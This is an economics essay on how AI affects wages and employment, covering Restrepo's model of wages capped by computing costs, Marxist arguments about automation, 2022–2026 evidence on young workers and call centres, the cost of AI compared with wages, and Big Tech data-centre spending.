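In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that once AI can do any job, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. This cost includes any energy and machinery needed for physical work. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

Suppose AI needs ten units of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour, and the accountant earns £40. At £8 a unit, the AI costs £80 an hour and the firm keeps the accountant. At £4, the two cost the same. At £2, no firm will pay an accountant more than £20 an hour, and at £1, no more than £10. An accountant who accepts £10 can still find work, because each hour they work frees ten units of computing for other uses. Restrepo expects the price to settle above zero because computing will always have other valuable uses.

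He then divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing, and AI eventually takes part in all of it. "Supplementary" work, which may include hospitality and the arts, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

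Growth now comes from computing, so wages stop rising with output. In the next table, all the work people do is equivalent to 100 units of computing, and each unit earns £1.

| Units of AI computing | Wages | Income from computing | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £100 | £100 | 50% |
| 900 | £100 | £900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | £100 | £9,900 | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row, but the labour share falls towards zero. In the last row, a tax of just over 1 per cent on income from computing would raise enough to pay everybody as much as they now earn. Everyone could then stop working without losing income, and output would fall by only 1 per cent. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of computing as ways to share the gains, but nothing in his model makes the owners agree to either.

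The outcome in the last row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform 10^21 calculations a second and that a human brain performs at least 10^15. On those figures, eight billion brains can do about 8,000 times as much as all the computers. The comparison is rough, because an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same task, such as preparing a tax return.

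Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Wages in individual trades could still fall sharply, as they do for the accountants above.

The apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh comes from the models' different starting points. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no computing, and his model contains no other machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also never earn less than they could produce without machines, but their wages start much higher because they use machines. People who left to form their own economy today would have to outbid firms run with AI for the land, tractors and fuel they needed. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs scarce resources other than labour and computing, although he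 expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful.

### What would still keep people employed

A shortage of computing power would protect workers for a while. If software suddenly becomes able to do a job but there are too few chips to run it, people keep doing most of that work. Korinek and Suh find that their wages fall as firms install more chips. Wages recover only after people have left those tasks altogether, and only if other tasks remain. Restrepo expects gradual change when chips are the obstacle, but when chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, workers can lose their jobs as soon as it arrives.

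In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, a shortage of land or minerals makes wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks are never automated. The shortage slows investment in new machines, so automation eventually outpaces that investment.

Some customers may insist on a person, but Restrepo doubts that this will matter much. He imagines an AI therapist that performs as well as the best human ones, is always available and never tires, and asks who would still choose a human. He argues that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch. That is plausible for therapy or medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less so for a concert or a football match, where customers pay to see particular people. More computing cannot replace the singer the audience came to see, so the ceiling on wages would not apply to that singer. How many people could make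 a living this way depends on how much everyone else wants to spend on them.

Laws could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", which a society may keep human even after machines can do them. They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, keeping people in work that machines could do. The government intervenes from year 14 of the twenty-year AGI scenario, and wages then keep rising instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

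### Marxist arguments that automation will stay limited

Several Marxist writers of the past decade think capitalism itself will hold automation back. Their arguments mostly concern an economy in which labour is cheap compared with machines. But if a worker needs £8 an hour to live on and AI can do the same work for £5, low wages can no longer protect the job unless someone else tops up the worker's pay, as the parishes did for the hand-loom weavers.

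Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), blames weak demand for labour mainly on slow economic growth. An industry's employment growth is roughly its output growth minus its growth in productivity, or output per worker. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 4, employment grows by 1 per cent. If output growth slows to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2, employment shrinks by 1 per cent, even though productivity is growing more slowly than before. Benanav thinks this happened in manufacturing as too many countries competed to sell similar goods. Most of the people affected could not afford to stay unemployed and took insecure, badly paid work.

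Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures give Benanav some support. The American wage bill per person grew 1.17 percentage points a year more slowly after 1987 than before, and slower productivity growth accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. But slow growth explains past unemployment better than it limits future automation. A firm that can replace £8 of labour with £5 of computing will gain by doing so even if its sales are flat, and slow growth elsewhere would make it harder for the displaced worker to find another job. Benanav argues that people could have more free time without waiting for further automation, by sharing the necessary work and using the technology they already have.

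Jason E. Smith argues in *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020) that many displaced workers end up in services such as care, cleaning and catering, which are hard to mechanise. Because so many people need these jobs, wages stay low and employers have little reason to invest in machines. Marx described the same process in English trades, and Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude that automation saves little where labour is cheap. If AI cost £5 an hour, low wages would no longer protect call centre and office workers from automation. Cleaners would be protected for longer, because replacing them takes a robot as well as software, but only until the two together cost less than £8 an hour.

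In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2021), the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt argues that people who hope for a work-free future misunderstand the incentives of private owners. Investors pay for profitable machines, whether or not those machines spare anyone unpleasant work. Deranty and Corbin also stress what they call the "capitalist imperative", and note that people still do some warehouse jobs because workers cost less than machines. When AI costs less than a living wage, however, the profit motive favours automation. Nieswandt's argument is then stronger as an account of who benefits, because private owners would still have no reason to pay people for not working.

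Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) treats new technology as part of a struggle between employers and workers over control of the job. On that view, automation could slow when workers are weak, because an employer whose staff cannot strike has less need of a machine to defeat them. Marx's examples of self-acting mules and machine tools fit this motive. But saving £3 an hour is reason enough for an employer to buy a machine even without the threat of a strike, and weak workers are less able to prevent the purchase or to bargain for shorter hours in return.

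In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff think AI could become part of the general equipment of an economy, as railways and electricity did. They also question Marx's grounds for saying that only human beings can create value. They argue that a machine with all the general abilities employers buy when they hire a person could in principle create value too, and that capitalism could then continue without human workers.

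Marxists who hold that value comes only from human labour will reject that conclusion. But even in Marx's theory, a single firm can profit from replacing its staff. If AI does their work for £5 an hour, no profit-seeking employer has a reason to pay them the £8 they need.

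## Whether AI has displaced workers, 2022–2026

By December 2026, American employers were hiring fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service. Economists had not found mass layoffs, falling pay in those jobs or higher unemployment that they could trace to AI. They disagreed about how much of the drop in hiring AI had caused, because in the same years interest rates had risen, employers had stopped expanding after the pandemic, and remote work had spread.

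Many studies start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They can rarely observe an employer choosing AI over a person, so they compare employment with an earlier trend, or compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. Their findings also depend on what they count. If an employer leaves a post empty, layoff figures don't include it, and the person who might have filled it may take worse-paid work and never count as unemployed.

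### Office jobs that never opened

The broadest estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

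The size of the shortfall depends on the period used to calculate the trend. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier counted 3 million missing jobs in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He based the trend on 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by a steady 1.9 per cent a year. The longer period includes the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so it gives a slower trend and a smaller gap.

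The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. White-collar employment peaked five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also reports that the decline began long before AI threatened office jobs on a large scale. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

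Levanon doubts that employers were only correcting for overhiring. The information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for 246,000 of his 3 million missing jobs, compared with about 2 million in professional and business services and 735,000 in finance. Employment in these industries had only just returned to its old trend in late 2022. The gap then kept widening while output grew, though it should have narrowed after a correction.

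Rising output per worker suggests that firms found ways to manage with fewer people. But moving an accounts department abroad also raises a firm's output per American worker, and a comparison with past growth can't separate that effect from AI's.

The same report more usefully compares industries that use a lot of AI with the broader economy. In those industries, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Interest rates affect employers whether or not they use AI, so rates do not easily explain why the share was lower in only some industries. RAISE US has an interest in the subject, since its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

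### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence concerns people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks, and divided the occupations into fifths.

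Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group was 19 per cent smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the less exposed one. Experienced workers had no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent.

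About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not measure how many young people AI has put out of work. If ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, one group loses ten workers and the other gains ten, so the gap widens by twenty although all ten have jobs. Employment of the whole age group in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent.

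Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared how people use AI in different occupations, based on an index that sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude into requests to do a task and requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly asked Claude to do tasks. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly asked for help, and among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in those occupations. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the displacement effect seems to fall on beginners, while some experienced workers gain from higher productivity.

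One possible reason is that beginners know mainly what they learned from books and courses, which language models also learn from. Experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. In the factories Marx described, machines such as the self-acting mule instead replaced skills that took years to learn.

### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed the pandemic, remote work or overhiring by technology firms (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested several of these explanations. The table below compares young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, at firms that were in the sample from 2018.

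| Occupations made comparable in | Relative change, Nov 2022 – June 2026 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18% | −25% to −11% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of college graduates | −9% | −19% to +1% |
| All three | −8% | −19% to +3% |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. The occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the ones AI affects least. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office work.

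A correction after the pandemic explains part of the decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but it should have ended by now. In 2020, the number of young workers in these occupations grew about 13 percentage points more than in the least exposed ones. That relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, but the relative decline continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the 2018–2019 level. Excluding technology firms makes little difference.

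Offshoring is harder to rule out, because the screen-based work that AI can do is also the easiest to send abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which are also difficult to move abroad. Among these jobs, young people's employment still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. So offshoring is probably not the whole explanation, though it may account for some losses in other occupations.

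Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method as closely as they could to payroll records, greater AI exposure was still associated with fewer junior hires. The two kinds of data seem to give different results, and nobody has settled which is closer to the truth.

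Differences in education are the most serious difficulty with the estimate. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it, and the range then includes zero. If lost schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, education is a separate cause and the smaller estimate is better. But AI is good at the standard, written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. There are also few similar occupations to compare, since graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

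Some evidence suggests that degrees are not the whole cause. In occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed ones. In occupations with many graduates, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference.

ADP's records also over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists add that estimates controlling for changes in each firm's total hiring now depend more on the method used. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI probably explains part of it, but the data do not show how much.

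### Layoffs, pay and unemployment

The gap in young people's employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and that the drop was no smaller in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. If firms were dismissing young people to replace them with AI, more of them should be leaving exposed jobs.

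Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo therefore argues that beginners face a general shortage of openings, in an economy where employers hire and fire few people. Such a shortage could hurt beginners in exposed occupations more, because people often look for their first job in these occupations after university. But the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

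There is some evidence of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in California that suggests higher layoff rates among workers with degrees who are exposed to AI. In the summer of 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov poll 1,250 American workers. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion, and 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

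Three per cent of that sample is fewer than forty people, and they may not know why their employer dismissed them. A survey of workers can also miss people who lost a job and have not found another. It cannot count those who never got an interview because a firm decided it needed fewer trainees.

Base pay has not clearly fallen in jobs exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew a little more slowly in the more exposed occupations, at every age. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work, so they could miss some cuts. Still, there is no sign yet of the wage ceiling that the price of computing sets in Restrepo's model. The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard likewise found little effect on earnings.

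Official unemployment figures are the strongest evidence against a crisis among graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to examine June through August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for any resulting rise in graduate unemployment to be visible.

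Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations open to remote work, which supports the critics who blame remote work.

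Fairlie and Wu compare recent graduates with older graduates and other young people, which removes the effect of anything that affected all three groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The comparison would also miss any harm that AI did to all three equally. And because a household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates, it could miss a small rise.

These results are compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the government survey, while the payroll records have one fewer young programmer. The survey therefore shows that graduates are finding work, though perhaps not the work they trained for.

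Researchers who look at the whole economy also find little change. In June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization concluded in the same month that large-scale displacement remained limited. Both findings appear in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan. In ADP's records, total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

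### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement among experienced workers because chatbots already answer customers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio compiles its workforce data largely from online profiles. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent.

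A worldwide count handles offshoring better than the American studies can, because the total stays the same if a company closes a call centre in Ohio and opens an equally large one in Manila. Revelio also compared call centres in middle-income countries with other office work in the same places. The two grew together before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring does not explain the difference.

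Revelio's comparison would also count jobs lost to other kinds of automation, and companies have long tried to move customers from the telephone to websites and apps. Some firms have announced plans to use AI, though. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save between €150 million and €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts.

The Philippines is an exception to the worldwide pattern. Its industry association reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of almost 4 per cent. That brought the total to 1.68 million, a figure Ayeng (2026) also reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* that South Africa's association counted 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, the best result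 since 2018.

Trade associations have a reason to present their industries as healthy, but both their figures and Revelio's could be right. The Philippine total includes other work, such as processing medical records, and it covers 2025, while the steepest fall Revelio found came in 2026. The Philippines could also be taking a larger share of a shrinking market. Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries.

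AI may help that shift along. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. Software that translates between customers and agents lets a firm hire people who do not speak the customer's language. An American agent would then lose the job because of AI, but a cheaper worker abroad would do it, not a machine. Total employment need not fall, and the work takes as many hours as before.

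AI can also make each agent more productive. Punongbayan mentions a 2025 study in which agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. A firm handling the same number of problems would then need 87 agents for every 100 it had before. Philippine employment can keep growing only if lower costs or new clients bring in enough extra work, which is the condition Hobson described in 1893.

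That growth may already be weakening. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reported in July that outsourcing revenue was still rising but employment was growing more slowly. The association had hoped the wider outsourcing industry would employ 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of an ambitious target, which would have required growth of nearly 10 per cent a year. American politicians also want to discourage companies from using foreign call centres, which could make clients hesitate regardless of what AI can do.

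### Where displaced workers go

Marx expected displaced workers to crowd into other trades and accept lower pay there. Revelio's figures on former call-centre workers in middle-income countries partly match this. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher than in their old ones.

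So these countries had growing, better-paid office jobs, but most people who left call centres did not get them. This supports Marx's objection to the compensation theory, that new jobs may go to people other than those the machine displaced. However, Revelio's figures include people who left by choice. Some would have moved to a worse-paid job anyway, perhaps for shorter hours or to be nearer home.

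Testing Marx's claim that overcrowding lowers wages for everyone in a trade would require tracking pay in the jobs that former call-centre workers take and comparing it with pay in similar jobs that few of them enter. Revelio's figures show that many individuals earn less after moving, but not whether their arrival reduced anyone else's pay.

In the United States, some young people may be going into care work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), a monthly update of the payroll study, shows employment of home health aides growing faster among 22- to 25-year-olds than in other age groups. AI can do little of an aide's work, and the job is poorly paid. The payroll data are consistent with Jason E. Smith's argument about low-paid services, but they do not show that the new aides would otherwise have worked in offices, or that an increase in applicants has held down aides'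 wages.

Workers often need new qualifications to get better jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, project that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to find a different kind of work over the next decade. The number could be anywhere from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate. They expect many of the growing jobs to be in healthcare, construction and management, and to pay more than the declining ones. But only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85 per cent of those jobs require a certificate or other credential.

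These projections rest on assumptions about automation, so they are not evidence that 11 million people will have to move. They do illustrate a problem Marx raised about workers who had spent years on one operation. An economy can create more jobs than it loses and still leave a fifty-year-old office clerk unable to take one, if the vacancies are for nurses. The clerk may then compete for the remaining clerical work, or for jobs that anyone can do.

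### How fast the picture is changing

The gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Worldwide, call-centre employment fell faster in the latest quarter of Revelio's data than in any earlier quarter. But exposed work as a whole has not suddenly collapsed. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported that employment in highly exposed American occupations was 0.1 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed grew by 1.1 per cent. A month before, Richardson had reported a fall of 0.2 per cent in the highly exposed occupations and a rise of 0.6 per cent in the least exposed.

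Berger (2026) judged in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the wider American labour market was improving by September. A recovery makes displacement harder to see, because growing firms can hire people who would otherwise be unemployed. It could also help to test the explanations for weak hiring of young programmers and customer-service staff. If that hiring recovers with the rest of the market, the critics who blamed a general lack of openings will look right, but if it does not, AI becomes a more likely cause.

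The figures also lag behind the technology. The payroll study ends in June 2026, so it does not cover the effects of AI models released since then. And an employer who cuts staff only by leaving vacancies empty can cut only as fast as people leave. If a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, halving the workforce takes between six and seven years, while dismissals could do it in a week.

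## What AI costs compared with wages, and who profits, 2022–2026

An employer who leaves a vacancy unfilled saves money only if the software that does the work costs less than the person would have. In the first years after ChatGPT, it often cost more. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated where American firms would save money by replacing people with computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Tasks that such software might do accounted for 1.6 per cent of pay in businesses outside farming, but only 23 per cent of that pay was for tasks that would have been cheaper to automate.

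Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking that ingredients have not spoiled. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, saving about $14,000 a year in wages, or about $21,000 with benefits. Even a minimal system, with free data and free computing, would need a small engineering team costing $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. Over five years, with later costs and savings discounted at 5 per cent a year, the bakery would spend about $723,000 to save labour worth $95,000. The bakery would need 39 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

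Cheaper computing could not have helped this bakery, because the calculation treats computing as free. The bakery needed a system that someone else had already built, and general-purpose models now come close to that. One company pays to train the model, and millions of customers describe their tasks to it in ordinary language.

### A day of physics for $2.33

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which a leading expert could finish in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per calculation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 right at $4.81 per calculation, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, got 27 right at 75 cents.

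One of the problems, about a kind of black hole, requires finding a published calculation for five dimensions, adapting it to four, and writing a program to solve the resulting equations. One of the physicists behind the published version needed about a day. If that physicist costs a university $80 an hour in pay and benefits, the day costs $640, and the model's price is less than 0.5% of that.

But the physicist still has to write out the problem and check the answer. Suppose writing it out takes half an hour and checking takes two hours, and that the physicist spots every wrong answer and then does the calculation by hand.

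| Average cost of one calculation | Physicist alone | With GPT-6 Astra | With DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | none | $2.33 | $0.75 |
| Writing out the problem | none | $40 | $40 |
| Checking the answer | none | $160 | $160 |
| Redoing wrong answers | none | $13 | $294 |
| Doing the calculation | $640 | none | none |
| **Total** | **$640** | **$215** | **$495** |
| Physicist's hours | 8 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

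Astra cuts the cost by two-thirds, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the physicist's time. DeepSeek costs a third as much as Astra per attempt but more than twice as much overall, because the physicist has to redo almost half the calculations. The physicist would be better off without Astra only if checking took more than seven hours.

The table includes no cost for checking the physicist's own work, so that column is lower than it should be. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

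Whether an answer is worth checking depends on what a mistake would cost. One in fifty of Astra's answers is wrong. If an unnoticed error costs $100, a firm would do better to skip the check and accept an average loss of $2 per calculation. Checking saves money once an error would cost more than about $8,600, as it easily could in a bridge design or a medical dose. Liability can therefore lead firms to keep people on a task even when the model is nearly always right.

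The physicists used off-the-shelf software, but a company may also have to pay to connect a model to its records and maintain the connection. If that took the small engineering team from the bakery example, the company would need about 680 calculations in the first year, each saving $425, to break even.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms will often automate only part of a task, even in the long run. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so it may be cheaper to have people do the rest. In the paper's model, a single firm would gain by automating work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, and the figure rises sharply if all firms share one system. The study measured these costs by training vision systems for particular tasks. Astra reached 98 per cent on the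 physics problems without any such training, so near-perfect accuracy is already cheap for some work. The physicist in the table stays involved mainly because someone has to verify the answer.

Less routine work costs more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests models on whole research projects, Astra at its highest setting cost an average of $26.91 per attempt, and one attempt in twenty cost more than $90. Failed attempts can cost far more than successful ones. When a pre-release version of Astra tried 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it settled two, and the other 66 attempts each used up a $300 budget. Counting the failures, each settled conjecture cost roughly $10,000, thousands of times the price of a routine calculation.

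Physicists also still have to decide which calculations are worth doing, and Chandra and colleagues found that current models are poor at choosing problems. But the researchers no longer think calculations like these are suitable original research for beginners, who used to learn by doing them. In other jobs that AI can do, employers have cut hiring most for young workers.

### Why AI gets cheaper

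The price of a given task falls partly because developers find better designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests of AI into a single scale and estimates that these improvements reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year.

If the cost of running a model fell as fast, the $2.33 calculation would cost 39 cents after a year. The total in the table would fall only from $215 to $213, because the physicist's time would cost the same. Cheaper computing saves more when firms use it to reduce that time. For example, they could run the same problem on several models and ask the physicist to check the answers only when they differ. This would miss mistakes that the models share, as on the black-hole problem, where two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without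 adapting them.

In Marx's terms, this cheapens constant capital, as cheaper cotton did for spinning mills. But total spending on AI equipment has risen sharply because developers train larger models and customers use them more.

Falling AI costs can hurt early buyers of chips. A better chip lowers the value of existing chips, just as newer net-making frames lowered the value of the ones Babbage described. Better software has a less certain effect. It lets an old chip do more work, which makes the chip more useful if demand grows but leaves it idle if demand doesn't.

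### Where wages are low

Marx thought English stone-breakers earned too little for a stone-breaking machine to be worth buying. By the same reasoning, AI should spread more slowly where people are poorly paid. But the price of using a model is now seldom high enough to slow its spread. In the physics example, Astra saves 5.3 hours of work for $2.33, so using it saves money if the physicist costs more than 44 cents an hour.

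Fixed costs are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year to connect an AI system to its records and keep it working, and the system saves each clerk 500 hours a year. The firm breaks even with eight clerks if they cost $25 an hour, but needs fifty if they cost $4. An outsourcing company with thousands of staff would recover the expense at either wage, but an office of twenty in a poor country would not.

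The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates tasks separately for each country and counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do a substantial part of it well enough and at an acceptable cost. The same task can therefore be exposed in Germany but not in Kenya.

Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment began to fall first in rich countries, where agents cost more, as the wage limit predicts. Call centres in middle-income countries later stalled or shrank too. Low wages may have delayed automation there, as they did for the hand-loom weavers, although differences in language and in the kind of calls could also explain the order.

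In rich countries, low pay protects workers from automation most when they work for small firms and do many different tasks. Svanberg and colleagues found that some such tasks were not worth automating even if the system cost only $1,000. General-purpose models weaken this protection for office workers, because one subscription covers drafting letters, checking invoices and answering customers. They weaken it less for bakers, whose work also includes physical tasks such as kneading dough.

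### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Customers pay a few dollars for a day's calculation, but the companies that supply the computing are spending on a scale with few precedents. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, some running for 30 years. The total also includes some commitments unrelated to data centres.

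Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres will require investment of about 3.6 per cent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways or electrification during their booms. The same five companies spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In 2026 they will probably spend over $800 billion, more than their businesses bring in as cash, for the first time.

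Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on buildings and equipment than they have left after running costs. They can still report a profit, because company accounts spread the cost of buildings and equipment over the years they last. Suppose a company has $80 billion left after running costs and spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, but it deducts only $20 billion of the spending in the first year and reports a profit of $60 billion. If it spends the same amount every year and its income does not grow, the deduction reaches $100 billion in the fifth year, and the profit becomes a loss of $20 billion.

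### Early investment, bubble or falling rate of profit

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares AI spending to the early years of the company's cloud business, which needed years of investment before demand caught up and now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Demand is growing. Alphabet reported in July that its cloud revenue had risen by 82 per cent, but investors worried more about its costs, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026).

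OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies hold, according to ComSoc's *Ookla*. Both pay for their computing partly with investors' money, so if investors lost confidence, the cloud companies could lose half their orders. A study described in International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to earn the return it assumes, but forecasts only $3.6 trillion.

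The low prices that make AI attractive to employers help explain this gap. In the physics example, using Astra saves the university $425, while the supplier receives $2.33. If competition keeps prices that low, suppliers need a huge number of customers, and most of the gain goes to the firms that use AI or to those firms' customers.

A fall in the rate of profit, in Marx's sense, would come later, after competition had spread AI to firms across the economy. The three explanations therefore lead to different predictions.

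| Explanation | What the next few years would bring |
|---|---|
| Early investment | Revenue from AI grows faster than spending on equipment, and free cash flow recovers |
| Bubble | Data centres stand partly empty, customers cancel orders, and owners write down the value of their equipment |
| Falling rate of profit | Data centres are busy, but profit per dollar of capital falls across the economy |

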